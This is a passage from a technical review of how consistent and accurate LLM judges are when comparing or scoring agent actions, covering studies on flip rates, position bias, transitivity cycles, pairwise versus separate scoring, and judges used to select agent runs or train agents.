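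If 43 of 50 verdicts favour the same answer, the flip rate is 14 per cent. The average flip rate was 13.3 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, 13.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini and 13.6 per cent overall.

Most verdicts behind that average were nearly fixed, but a minority were close to chance. The judges' median flip rates were only 4 and 6 per cent, yet each judge had a rate above 20 per cent on eight tasks. The highest was 56 per cent. A rate above 50 per cent is possible because a tie is a third outcome.

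This flip rate is lower than the repeat flip rate, which is how often two runs of the same question disagree. If a judge gives its usual verdict 86 per cent of the time and the opposite verdict 14 per cent, two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 24 per cent. If the flip rate averages 13.6 per cent across tasks, two runs would disagree between 14 and 24 per cent of the time, depending on how the unstable verdicts are spread among the tasks.

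Yagubyan also randomised the order of the two answers, so the 50 trials were not exact repeats. A perfectly repeatable judge that always chose the first answer would therefore have a flip rate of about 50 per cent. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the average flip rate to 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini, but one pair still reached 50 per cent. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small variations in the provider's computing. If the order was still random, position bias is a simpler explanation for the pair that reached 50 per cent.

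The figures come from two small models made by one company, and from pairs in which both answers were good. Pairs with an obvious winner would probably produce fewer flips. So the results are better evidence that verdicts on some pairs are very unstable than of how often a current judge would contradict itself about an agent's actions.

When Yagubyan rewrote the prompt without changing its meaning, the most common verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of these changes could be chance, because each prompt had only 20 trials per case. If a judge's verdicts on a pair are almost evenly split, most can easily favor one answer in the first 20 trials and the other in the next 20, even with the same wording.

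Taking a majority vote helps more for some pairs than for others. A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 in 86.6 per cent of cases. The majority of three verdicts matched it in about 90 per cent, and the majority of 11 in 95 per cent. For the 15 least stable tasks, it took 15 verdicts to reach 90 per cent, and even 50 were not enough to reach 95 per cent. It therefore makes sense to collect a few verdicts on every pair first, and more only where those disagree.

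Anyone who runs such a test should check that the judge generates a new reply to each request. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that 99.8 per cent of repeated requests had returned an exact stored copy of an earlier reply. The service between the researcher and the models was saving replies to avoid paying for them twice. Without a check on each reply's identifier, every judge would have looked perfectly consistent.

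### Scores that disagree with choices

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares a judge's separate scores for two answers with its choice between them, and counts any mismatch as a contradiction. If action B scores 4 and action C scores 3, choosing C or declaring a tie is a contradiction. If both score 4, choosing either one is a contradiction. The *conflict ratio* is the share of pairs with a contradiction.

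This definition is broader than strict score–choice inconsistency because it also counts choices between actions with equal scores. Such choices may only mean that the scale is too coarse.

TrustJudge's remedy is to recover the differences that whole numbers hide. A model that writes "4" has usually also given some probability to "3" and "5". The method has three steps:

1. Ask for a score on a finer scale, such as 1 to 100 instead of 1 to 5.
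2. Take the probability the model assigns to each possible score, and rescale these probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. Multiply each score by its probability, add up the results, and convert the total back to the original scale.

The total is the *expected score*. The table gives an example on a five-point scale, with invented probabilities for two actions that would both get a written score of 4.

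| Action | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3.8 |

With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the method reduced the conflict ratio from 23.32 to 14.89 per cent. With GPT-4o, the ratio fell from 27.95 to 22.60 per cent. For the Llama judge, each half of the method achieved much of the reduction on its own. Using probabilities on the five-point scale reduced the ratio to 17.08 per cent, and using the finer scale with ordinary scores reduced it to 17.94 per cent. G-Eval, an older method that also weights scores by their probabilities, reached 15.77 per cent.

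Some of the improvement comes from how contradictions are counted. Expected scores have many decimal places, so two answers rarely tie, and contradictions from choosing between tied answers almost disappear. The conflict ratio doesn't separate this effect from the drop in pairs where the judge scored one answer higher but chose the other.

When a judge scores two answers almost equally but still chooses one, either the scores miss a real difference or the choice doesn't reflect one. Yagubyan argues for the second explanation. On a ten-point scale, the average gap between two answers' scores was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and a statistical test found no significant difference, yet the judges usually picked a winner.

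The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The test combined all 29 tasks, so it measured whether one set of answers scored higher overall. Every task could have a clear winner without either set scoring higher overall, if the wins were split between them. The two sets also averaged about 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room for a better answer to score higher.

A single score was certainly too noisy to show such gaps, since repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. But Yagubyan collected 50 scores for each answer, which reduces the standard error of the gap between two averages to about 0.12 points. A gap of 0.36 points is three times that, so on some tasks the averaged scores probably did favour one answer. The study didn't have the outside standard needed to decide whether the judge's choice was right.

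### Cycles in a judge's choices

A cycle in an AI judge's verdicts may come from random variation, position bias or conflicting criteria. When criteria conflict, a judge that counts how many criteria each action wins can produce a cycle without making any errors. TrustJudge counts two kinds of transitivity violation. In the first, C beats B and B beats A, but C doesn't beat A. In the second, C ties with B and B ties with A, but C doesn't tie with A.

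The second kind isn't always a fault, because a judge that treats small differences as ties may still choose a winner when two of those differences add up. Wang and colleagues report that most of the violations they found involved ties.

They measure the share of sets of four or five answers that contain at least one violation. This makes the problem look more common than a count of triples would, because a set of five answers contains ten triples. The ordinary result for Llama-3.1-70B was 15.22 per cent of sets of five, so as few as 1.5 per cent of triples may have contained a violation.

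If swapping the order of two actions reverses the judge's choice, the ordinary method records a tie. TrustJudge instead adds each outcome's probabilities from the two orders and picks the outcome with the largest total. In this invented example, the ordinary method records a tie because whichever of B and C comes first wins.

| Order | C wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| C first | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
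| B first | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

TrustJudge gives the win to C. With this change, the share of sets of five that contained a violation fell from 15.22 to 4.40 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B, from 24.33 to 6.01 per cent for GPT-4o, and from 54.69 to 17.76 per cent for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

Many of the original violations involved ties that the swap rule had created, so a method that records fewer ties will have fewer such violations. But the probabilities must also contain a consistent signal, because breaking the ties at random would have created new cycles.

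The evidence that the verdicts became more accurate is weaker. Agreement with human-checked verdicts rose from 80.42 to 81.61 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B, and from 72.06 to 78.91 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B. But a tie counts as wrong when the checked verdict has a winner, so picking winners at random would turn about half of those ties into correct answers.

### Close candidates and the choice of baseline

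Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether cycles are more common among similar candidates. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged answers from three models at a time, comparing each pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences broke transitivity on 3.98 per cent of instructions when the three models differed clearly in ability, and on 8.45 per cent when all three were close.

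GPT-3.5-Turbo violated transitivity on 21 to 23 per cent of instructions, whether or not the models being compared were close in quality. This is close to the 25 per cent expected from tossing a coin for each pair. On more than 96 per cent of instructions, swapping the order of the answers changed its preference in at least one of the three comparisons.

Position bias doesn't explain every cycle. GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles even on instructions where all three of its preferences stayed the same after the order of the responses was swapped. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge's unstated criteria are responsible, as in rock, paper, scissors. Giving the judge a checklist reduced cycles slightly. Asking it to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased cycles, and allowing ties increased both.

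Cycles largely disappeared when the researchers averaged over all the instructions, and no three models formed one. But the win rates still didn't fit the Bradley–Terry model. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o won equally often against each other, so they should have had the same win rate against Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4o beat it 68 per cent of the time and GPT-4-Turbo 72 per cent.

Such small differences matter when every candidate is compared with only one opponent. Many leaderboards rank models by how often they beat a fixed *baseline* model. The researchers ranked 20 models using each of the 20 as the baseline in turn, and only four kept the same place in every ranking. On average, two of these rankings put 61 per cent of the models in the same position.

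Comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley–Terry model gave a ranking slightly closer to one based on human votes. The rank correlation rose from 95.0 to 96.4 per cent on one measure and from 82.1 to 86.3 per cent on another. The researchers also propose a schedule that needs fewer comparisons, placing a new model by comparing it with opponents near its estimated level. This schedule uses about five opponents for a list of 20 models and performed almost as well.

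An agent's designer could make the same mistake by comparing each proposal only with "do nothing". Suppose B beats inaction 70 per cent of the time and C beats it 60 per cent, but C usually beats B when the judge compares them directly. Comparing each with inaction helps to decide whether either action is acceptable, but it is a poor way to choose between them.

### Sage: the same judge on easy and hard sets

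Later judges have the same weakness with similar candidates. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Sage, a test with 650 questions and six answers to each. Judges compared all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders. In the easy version, the six answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, they all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is closer to how an agent generates several proposals with one model.

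The first measure is the share of pairs whose verdict changes after a swap, including changes to or from a tie. The table shows this share for six of the 13 judges, along with how often their separate scores agreed with their choices.

| Judge | Changed after swap, easy | Changed after swap, hard | Scores match choices, easy | Scores match choices, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 68.5% | 32.5% |
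| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5% | 39.6% | 67.9% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 77.7% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% | 70.2% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 61.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% | 46.2% | 38.4% |

The judges' scores and choices matched far less often on the hard set. Tied scores may explain part of this, because six similar answers from one model will often get the same score. Ties might also help explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro, the steadiest judge after a swap, ranked only eighth of the 13 judges there for agreement between scores and choices.

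Sage's second measure is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts on a question that would have to change to fit a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. It mostly repeats the first measure, because each pair with conflicting verdicts needs at least one change. Gemini 2.5 Pro had conflicts on 25.0 per cent of the 15 pairs per question in the hard set, which required at least 3.75 changes on average. The actual average was 4.08, so cycles and other contradictions added only about 0.33. For GPT-5-Chat, they added about 0.16 to a total of 6.70.

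This suggests that, for these judges, fixing the order effect would remove more contradictions than looking for cycles. Cycles may not be rare, though. When a pair's verdicts conflict, the calculation can keep whichever verdict fits the ranking better, which hides some cycles.

Feng and colleagues also provide direct evidence for fixing the criteria. They suspected that judges were changing their standards from one pair to the next, which they called *situational preference*, so they had a judge write a rubric once for each question and apply it to every pair of answers. On the hard set, this reduced the first measure by 16.1 per cent and the second by 11.0 per cent, so most of the inconsistency remained.

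Other remedies had mixed results. Combining several models' verdicts usually beat the best single model in the group, by 2 to 15 per cent. Having copies of one model debate the answers reduced consistency in most tests. More reasoning helped the one model whose reasoning effort the researchers varied. But Wang and colleagues found that a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason had a conflict ratio of 58.75 per cent, about twice that of the ordinary version, so training a model to solve mathematical problems doesn't necessarily make it a better judge.

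Twenty graduate students also judged a sample of 50 questions, with different students judging the two orders of each pair. Their verdicts differed on 14.5 per cent of pairs in the easy set and 33.2 per cent in the hard one, but these figures include disagreement between people. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro are lower, but they compare one model with itself.

### Evidence for comparing in pairs

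Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, supplies the outside standard missing from Yagubyan's study. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 questions from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared the results with an existing set of reference scores. The study measures usefulness by *recovery*:

recovery = (value of the judge's picks − value of random picks) / (value of the best picks − value of random picks).

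Choosing at random gives 0 per cent and always choosing the best answer gives 100. Choosing by GPT-5's scores gave only 21.0 per cent, although the scores had a respectable overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores.

The correlation was misleading because it partly measured the ability to recognise which questions got better answers, which doesn't help anyone choose between answers to the same question. About three-quarters of the variation in GPT-5's scores was between questions, some of which got better answers than others from every model. Within questions, the correlation was only 0.27. Similarly, a judge might correctly score every proposal for a harmless task above every proposal for a dangerous one, but still be unable to pick the safest proposal for the full disk.

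Ties were another problem. GPT-5 could use any number from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 of them, and it gave both answers the same score in 67 per cent of the pairs of answers to the same question.

Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs directly. The share of ties fell from 59.8 to 3.9 per cent, and recovery rose from 21.1 to 61.2 per cent. GPT-5's scores had tied on 3,662 pairs where the reference scores favoured one answer. On these pairs, direct comparison was right 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. GPT-5 could therefore detect differences between answers that did not appear in its scores.

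However, comparison did worse than scoring in a stricter test with four candidates. For GPT-4.1-mini, scoring each answer once gave a recovery of 26.2 per cent, while comparing all six pairs once gave 12.3 per cent. For GPT-5, the figures were 79.8 and 68.6 per cent. These tests used only 100 and 40 questions, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain, but the results are a good reason not to assume that success with two candidates carries over to four.

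Anand makes a different case for comparison, based on how well judges can tell AI systems apart over many questions. Differences between systems make up part of the variation in verdicts. Another part comes from a judge favouring some systems more than other judges do. Asking more questions averages out most random error but not this second part, so reliability with one judge has a ceiling:

ceiling = V_s / (V_s + V_sj),

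where V_s is the variance between systems and V_sj is the variance caused by judges differing about particular systems. With pairwise comparison in both orders, the ceiling was 0.986. With scores, it ranged from 0.600 to 0.792 across four sets of questions.

Those lower figures come from a panel of nine judges that included an old model and a deliberately weak one. With six current judges, the ceiling for scores ranged from 0.798 to 0.929. The pairwise test was also much smaller, with 11 systems after Anand removed incomplete data, and some of those systems were old and easy to tell apart. Without the oldest systems, the pairwise ceilings were 0.954 and 0.974, depending on which answer came first. Pairwise comparison still did better, but by a smaller margin than in the main results.

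The improvement depends on balancing the order in which answers are shown. The same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than second, and for one system the difference was 25 points. Anand collected 53 published claims that one system had a higher win rate than another, with a median improvement of 7.0 points. A researcher who always showed the new system's answer first could therefore produce a typical published improvement from position bias alone.

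### Evidence for scoring separately

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether irrelevant features affect choices more than they affect scores. Four open-weight judges first compared pairs of chatbot answers. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, use more words or flatter the user. The rewritten answer became the winner in about 35 per cent of cases with pairwise comparison and about 9 per cent with separate scores. The pairwise verdicts combined the results from both orders of the answers, so position bias is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference.

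Some of the changed verdicts may have been reasonable, since a longer answer to an open question can be better. A second experiment avoided this problem by telling the judges to consider only whether an answer followed formatting rules, such as using exactly three paragraphs. A program confirmed that both answers followed all the rules, so the right verdict was always a tie. Separate scores tied for 85 to 93 per cent of pairs, depending on the judge, but pairwise comparison produced a tie for only 2 to 7 per cent, even though the prompt allowed one.

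This is strong evidence that comparing proposals can lead a judge to prefer one because of an irrelevant difference. Suppose two proposals for the full disk would run the same command, but one calls it "a proven, completely safe clean-up". A judge that scores them separately might give both a 6, but one that sees them together has only the wording to tell them apart and may choose the confident version.

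### Why the results differ

The main numbers point in different directions.

| Test | What it measures | Pairwise | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landesberg, two candidates | Recovery (higher is better) | 61.2% | 21.1% |
| Landesberg, four candidates, GPT-5 | Recovery (higher is better) | 68.6% | 79.8% |
| Anand | Reliability ceiling (higher is better) | 0.986 | 0.798–0.929 |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Wins gained by adding an irrelevant feature (lower is better) | about 35% | about 9% |

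Much of the disagreement comes from ties. In both Landesberg's study and the formatting experiment, judges almost never declared a tie when they compared two answers. This helped when one answer was better, because the alternative was to choose at random between answers with equal scores, but it was a mistake when the answers were equally good.

An agent loses nothing when the judge favours the more confidently described of two equally good actions, but it chooses badly when a confident description makes a worse action win. In training, the bias matters even between equally good answers, because thousands of verdicts for the more confident one would teach the next model to sound confident.

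Scores may also appear robust partly because they are insensitive. If a judge gave every action a 5, flattery would never change the winner, but neither would a missing backup. A fair test of the two methods therefore also needs pairs that differ in one important fact.

Results also depend on how close the candidates are. On the pairs with tied scores, GPT-5's accuracy was 66.3 per cent when the reference scores were close and 94.1 per cent when they were far apart. A study with many easy pairs will therefore overstate how well comparison works for an agent choosing between variations on one plan.

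The studies also use different standards of truth. Landesberg treats the reference scores as correct, though they only estimate quality. Tripathi and colleagues use a program's check in the formatting experiment and the judge's own earlier verdicts in the rewriting experiment. Anand measures whether judges agree about which systems are better, but the judges could agree and all be wrong. A method could therefore do well in Anand's test and badly in Landesberg's.

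Finally, scoring and comparison use different amounts of computation. Landesberg's test with four candidates used four calls for scores and six for comparisons, with each pair shown in only one order. Position bias may therefore explain part of the poor result for comparison. Showing each pair in both orders would take 12 calls, enough to score each candidate three times.

Repeated scoring may sometimes be a better use of those calls. When Landesberg averaged five scores for each answer to 500 questions, the share with a tie for first place fell from 99 to 29 per cent, but accuracy rose only from 48.4 to 51.4 per cent. In Landesberg's simulation, scoring every answer once and rescoring only the top two if they were close gave 87 per cent of the improvement for 23 per cent of the extra calls.

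These results support using scores to reject unacceptable actions and identify the leading candidates, then breaking ties among them with pairwise comparisons run in both orders. If a comparison contradicts a large gap in scores, the designer should find out why before letting the agent act, since either method could be wrong.

### How a consistent judge can be wrong

A judge that always prefers the shorter command gives the same verdict every time, whichever command it sees first. Its choices never form a cycle, because length ranks all commands in a single order. If it also scores commands by length, its scores always match its choices. It would pass every consistency test in this section, but it would prefer a short command that deletes a whole folder of logs to a longer one that keeps the order records.

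Repeated voting can make this kind of error look more certain. Suppose a judge misreads "trim log files" as permission to delete them, and so picks the wrong action 70 per cent of the time. If its verdicts are independent, a majority of 11 picks the wrong action about 92 per cent of the time. Yagubyan's figure of 95 per cent for 11 verdicts measures only how reliably the vote recovers the judge's usual answer, which may be wrong.

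Inconsistency is still a useful warning of error. If the candidates have a true ranking, at least as many verdicts must be wrong as would have to change to remove the contradictions. Feng and colleagues also found that, across 13 judges, those with more contradictions tended to make more errors on questions with known answers. The rank correlation between errors and the swap measure was 0.89.

That correlation is across different models, so it can help a designer decide which judges to try first. It doesn't show that making one judge more consistent will make it more accurate. The judge that prefers short commands, for example, is already consistent. To catch its error, a designer needs test pairs with a known right answer, including some where the shorter command destroys data and the longer one doesn't.

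## Trials with agents: does comparing actions lead to better results?

Researchers can test whether a judge's choices are good, and not just consistent, by letting an agent act on them and checking the result. In most of the trials below, agents did better when a judge picked from several proposals than when they acted on their first one. It is harder to tell whether comparison caused the improvement, because the trials usually changed other things too, such as how much of the agent's work the judge could see.

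### A critic for search agents

A *critic* is a model that judges an agent's actions while it works. In *Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained a critic for agents that answer questions by searching documents. At each step, the agent either sends a search query or gives its final answer.

The critic learned from comparisons. The researchers ran agents on 1,000 questions, kept the runs that reached the right answer, and sampled several possible next actions at each step. GPT-4o then ranked these actions by three written criteria:

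- **Sufficiency:** the agent should answer if it has already found enough evidence, and otherwise keep searching.
- **Utility:** a query should be precise and relevant to the question.
- **Non-redundancy:** a query should not repeat an earlier one.

Each training example consists of a situation s, a preferred action a⁺ and a rejected action a⁻. The critic gives every action a score r, and training maximises the average of

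log σ(r(s, a⁺) − r(s, a⁻)),

where σ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry model, with scores in place of log strengths. If the critic scores the preferred action 1.2 and the rejected one 0.5, it gives the preferred action a 67 per cent chance of winning, and training widens the gap.

Once the agent is working, it samples ten candidate actions. The critic scores each one separately, no longer comparing them, and the agent carries out the action with the highest score.

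The scores still have no zero point, so the critic can pick the best of ten useless queries without detecting that all ten are useless. A score of 2 may also mean different things at different steps, because training only compares actions in the same situation.

The critic improved the results of agents that search in several steps. A critic trained on runs by one model, Llama-3.1-8B, also helped another, GPT-4o-mini. It raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 76.8 to 78.1 per cent, or about 17 more correct answers out of 1,273.

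Xiong and colleagues also tried training critics on other signals. On one set of questions, agents scored 57.9 out of 100 with the critic trained on GPT-4o's rankings, 55.6 with one trained only on whether final answers were right, and 49.6 with one trained by finishing the run from each step and checking the answer. The researchers say this is because an agent can often answer from memory after a useless search, so this method gives the useless search credit. This is good evidence for judging a step by written criteria when the final result is a poor guide to the quality of that step.

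Having more candidates helped only up to a point. Accuracy on MedQA fell from 72.8 per cent with 15 candidates per step to 71.2 per cent with 20. The drop is only about 20 questions, so it could be partly chance. The larger pool may also have lowered accuracy, because it is more likely to contain an action that the critic overrates, and such an action often gets the highest score.

### When both actions are useless

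Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *OS-Oracle*, object to using pairwise comparison for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. A judge that must choose between two actions will pick one even if neither is useful. Suppose an agent has opened the wrong menu and proposes clicking one of two buttons in it. The agent should go back, but clicking either button takes it further in the wrong direction.

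Their critic instead looks at one proposed action and gives a yes or no answer. If the answer is no, the agent proposes another action, with a limit of three attempts. The researchers tested the critic on OSWorld, a benchmark of several hundred tasks in ordinary desktop programs, where a script checks whether the agent has done what the user asked. With their critic, the success rate of the agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B rose from 29.2 to 31.0 per cent, a gain of six or seven tasks. With GPT-4o as the critic, the agent did worse than with no critic.

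The trained critic still made many mistakes. It agreed with human experts on 68 per cent of 738 actions, about the same as GPT-5. In one experiment, the researchers rewarded the critic during training when its verdict matched its stated reasons. The share of matching verdicts rose from 90.5 to 99.6 per cent, but accuracy fell slightly, from 66.1 to 65.3 per cent.

The objection is sound, but it applies only to forced choices. A pairwise judge that can answer "neither" avoids the problem, and so does a system that checks the winner against a minimum standard. Wu and colleagues chose their design because of this argument but did not test it against a pairwise critic. Their trial shows that a yes-or-no check can help an agent a little, but not that it works better than comparison.

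### Keeping the default action

A pointwise judge can also choose between acceptable actions if its scores are fine-grained enough. In *Bel*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) start with the action the agent would have taken by default and eight randomly sampled alternatives. Their software marks each click with a red circle on a separate copy of the screenshot, so the judge can see which button the click would hit. The judge then estimates the probability that each action is right, without seeing the others.

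The agent replaces its default only if

p₀ < τ and p* − p₀ ≥ m,

where p₀ is the probability for the default, p* is the highest probability for any candidate, τ is a threshold and m is a minimum lead. Suppose τ is 0.5 and m is 0.2. If the default gets 0.30 and the best alternative 0.60, the agent switches. If they get 0.45 and 0.60, it keeps the default because the lead is too small. It also keeps the default at 0.70 against 0.95, because 0.70 is above the threshold.

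The table shows how often the chosen action was right in six sets of recorded steps. Every method chose from the same candidates.

| Agent | Default action | Most common of nine | Qwen3-VL-8B as judge | Bel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-R1-3B | 60.7% | 61.5% | 62.8% | 65.4% |
| GUI-R1-7B | 65.4% | 65.5% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 46.7% | 48.3% | 54.3% | 58.8% |

Bel also helped two other agents complete more whole tasks in live tests on simulated Android phones. But none of the rival methods in the main comparison judged actions in pairs, so these results don't show whether pairwise comparison would have done better or worse.

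The order of the actions can affect which one is chosen even when the judge scores each action separately. When two candidates tie for the highest score in Bel, the earlier one wins. The default comes first, followed by the alternatives in the order the agent produced them. This should matter little when the judge returns precise probabilities, but it would matter more if the judge wrote round numbers, as GPT-5 did in Landesberg's test.

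Fan and colleagues also asked a much larger judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, to write a probability from 0 to 100. It did slightly worse on average than Qwen3-VL-8B, whose scores came from the probability it gave to the word "Yes". Coarse scores may help explain this, but the two judges also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scale.

### Choosing between finished runs

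A judge can also choose between finished runs, once their results are visible. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* tests a method of this kind, called Behavior Judge:

1. An agent attempts the same task several times, each time on a fresh copy of the same computer.
2. For each action, a model looks at the screenshots from before and after, and writes down what changed. If the action was a click, the software marks the spot on the first screenshot and adds an enlarged view of that area from the second.
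3. These notes, together with the first and last screenshots, make up a *behaviour narrative* of the run.
4. A judge reads all the narratives together, cites the differences between them and picks one run.

In the last step, the judge makes a listwise choice using a fixed list of guidelines, such as preserving a spreadsheet's layout, applying every relevant filter and closing any windows the agent has opened.

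The researchers ran an agent based on GPT-5 Mini ten times on each of 361 OSWorld tasks. The table shows how often the selected run succeeded.

| How the run was selected | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No selection (average of single runs) | 49.8% |
| Scoring each run separately | 50.4% |
| Comparing short summaries | 55.0% |
| Comparing screenshots only | 56.0% |
| Comparing captions of single screenshots | 56.8% |
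| Comparing behaviour narratives | 60.2% |

Comparing runs seems to improve results by almost ten points over scoring them separately, but the separate scoring was a weak baseline. It used a method adapted from a judge of web agents, gave each run a whole number from 1 to 5, and broke ties at random. With ten runs and five possible scores, some runs must tie, and several will often share the top score. Much of the selection may have been random, which would explain why the method completed only about two more tasks than an average single run. A finer scale would have made the test fairer by reducing ties.

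Choosing among the runs from screenshots alone scored 6.2 points higher than the average single run, and adding the written narratives raised the score by another 4.2 points. This suggests that about 60% of the gain came from comparing the runs with each other and the rest from the narratives.

That split is only approximate. The judge could take in only about 50 screenshots at a time, so it saw five from each of the ten runs, even though a run could last 100 steps. The narratives covered every step, so part of their advantage may come from giving the judge more information.

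Describing a run in words didn't help by itself, since short summaries and captions did about as well as screenshots. Recording what each action changed seems to be what helped. To measure the value of comparison directly, researchers would have to score each narrative separately on a fine scale. If that also produced a success rate of about 60 per cent, comparison would have added very little.

Another experiment varied the models that wrote and judged the narratives. A small Qwen3 model produced the runs and completed 33.3 per cent of tasks on average.

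| | Qwen3 judges | GPT-5 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 writes the narratives | 40.9% | 49.4% |
| GPT-5 writes the narratives | 44.7% | 51.5% |

When Qwen3 was both writer and judge, replacing only the judge with a better model added 8.5 points, and replacing only the writer added 3.8. A designer who can afford a strong model for only one role should therefore probably use it as the judge. Judging also costs less than writing. With GPT-5, an average run cost $0.72, writing its narrative cost $0.11, and judging ten narratives cost $0.03.

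### All at once or two at a time

The researchers also compared listwise choice with successive pairs, in which each new run meets the current winner.

| Runs per task | Successive pairs | Listwise choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.8% | 64.7% |
| 3 | 63.6% | 66.1% |
| 4 | 63.7% | 68.0% |
| 5 | 66.0% | 66.9% |

Listwise choice did better in every row. With two runs, the gap was almost two points, even though both methods make a single choice between two candidates and should give nearly the same result. If chance or a small difference in the prompts can produce a gap of that size, the larger gaps at three and four runs are weak evidence that listwise choice is better. The results still support the researchers' conclusion that one listwise call does about as well as several pairwise ones.

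Comparing every pair of runs in both orders might have done better than either method in the table, but for five runs it would take 20 calls instead of one.

### How good the judge's choices were

With ten runs by GPT-5, the success rate rose from 62.6 to 69.9 per cent. The judge could only make a difference on the 159 tasks where some runs had succeeded and others had failed. It picked a successful run in 78.4 per cent of them.

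Based on the other percentages, a random choice would have succeeded on about 62 per cent of those tasks, because most of them had more good runs than bad. The judge therefore achieved about 43 per cent of the possible improvement over random choice.

The researchers inspected the choices that OSWorld's script had marked as wrong and decided that many were acceptable. Counting those as correct raised the judge's accuracy to 92.8 per cent. The script rejects some valid solutions, so a correction is reasonable. But the researchers describe checking only the apparent failures, which can only raise the figure, because it would not find runs that the script had passed by mistake.

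The narrative was wrong in eight of the twelve clear failures that remained. For example, in one narrative the agent had changed a photo's colour setting to 17, when the screen showed −17. The other four failures involved an agent that could write code or click through menus, and sometimes failed to notice that its code had already done the job.

In one of these cases, the user wanted to hide the spreadsheet rows that contained "N/A". One run did this with code, confirmed the result and stopped. The judge instead chose a run in which the agent wrongly concluded that its code had failed and started again by hand. The researchers found that the judge preferred runs with richer descriptions of on-screen activity, and a run that uses a single piece of code has very little of it to describe.

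Tripathi and colleagues found a similar weakness when they made losing answers longer or more assertive. This weakness could easily affect the disk example. An agent that stripped out the debug lines with a single command would produce a one-line narrative, while an agent that edited a hundred files by hand would produce a long, diligent-sounding one, even if it damaged some of the files. Describing the final state of the disk in the same form for every run would remove much of the longer narrative's advantage.

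Using several models to produce the runs created another trade-off. The researchers tried four runs per task, divided evenly among the models. With GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, at least one run succeeded on 79.1 per cent of tasks, and the judge's choice succeeded on 71.6 per cent. Adding Gemini 3 and GPT-5 Mini raised the first figure to 80.5 per cent but lowered the second to 68.4 per cent, probably because the weaker models also gave the judge more bad runs to choose from. The judge's best result was 72.6 per cent, from five runs each by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, just above the 72.36 per cent reported for people.

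### Training under a changing principle

Developers can also use comparisons to train a model before deploying it. An early example is *Constitutional AI*, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in 2022. In its second stage, one model wrote two replies to a prompt that invited harmful behaviour. Another model chose between them using a written principle, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful reply. The researchers trained a preference model on these choices, then used it to reward the assistant for better replies.

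The researchers wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each pair of replies, so both replies in a pair were judged by the same principle, but the principle could change between pairs. They found that the preference model was more robust this way than when they used one principle throughout.

Changing the principle from one comparison to the next makes sense for training, because the quirks of any one wording partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons. It is riskier when a judge ranks three actions for an agent that is about to act. If one pair is judged on speed, the next on recoverability and the third on permission, the verdicts can form a cycle even if each is correct. The designer could avoid this by applying every principle to every pair and combining the results.

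### Tournaments as a training signal

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the same rubric for every comparison within a type of task. They train agents for open-ended work, such as planning a trip, where no script can check the answer. The agent attempts the same task several times, and training makes the better attempts more likely.

A common approach scores each attempt separately, subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation:

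A = (score − average) / standard deviation.

The result, A, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the attempt. Suppose four travel plans score 0.84, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.86. Their values of A are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, so a difference of 0.02 has a strong effect on training. If scoring the same plan again typically changes its score by 0.02, training may be rewarding random error. In an example from their training, Zhang and colleagues found that repeated scores for one attempt varied about as much as scores for different attempts.

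In ArenaRL, the judge sees two whole attempts together, including the agent's reasoning and its use of tools such as maps and search engines. It scores each from 0 to 10 on each criterion. For travel plans, three criteria cover the agent's research and four, including feasibility and clarity, cover its answer. The research counts for 60 per cent of the total and the answer for 40. The judge scores each pair in both orders, and the system adds the two sets of scores together.

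The researchers tried five tournament designs:

- **Round robin:** every attempt meets every other.
- **Anchor:** every attempt meets one reference attempt, which the agent produced with its randomness turned off.
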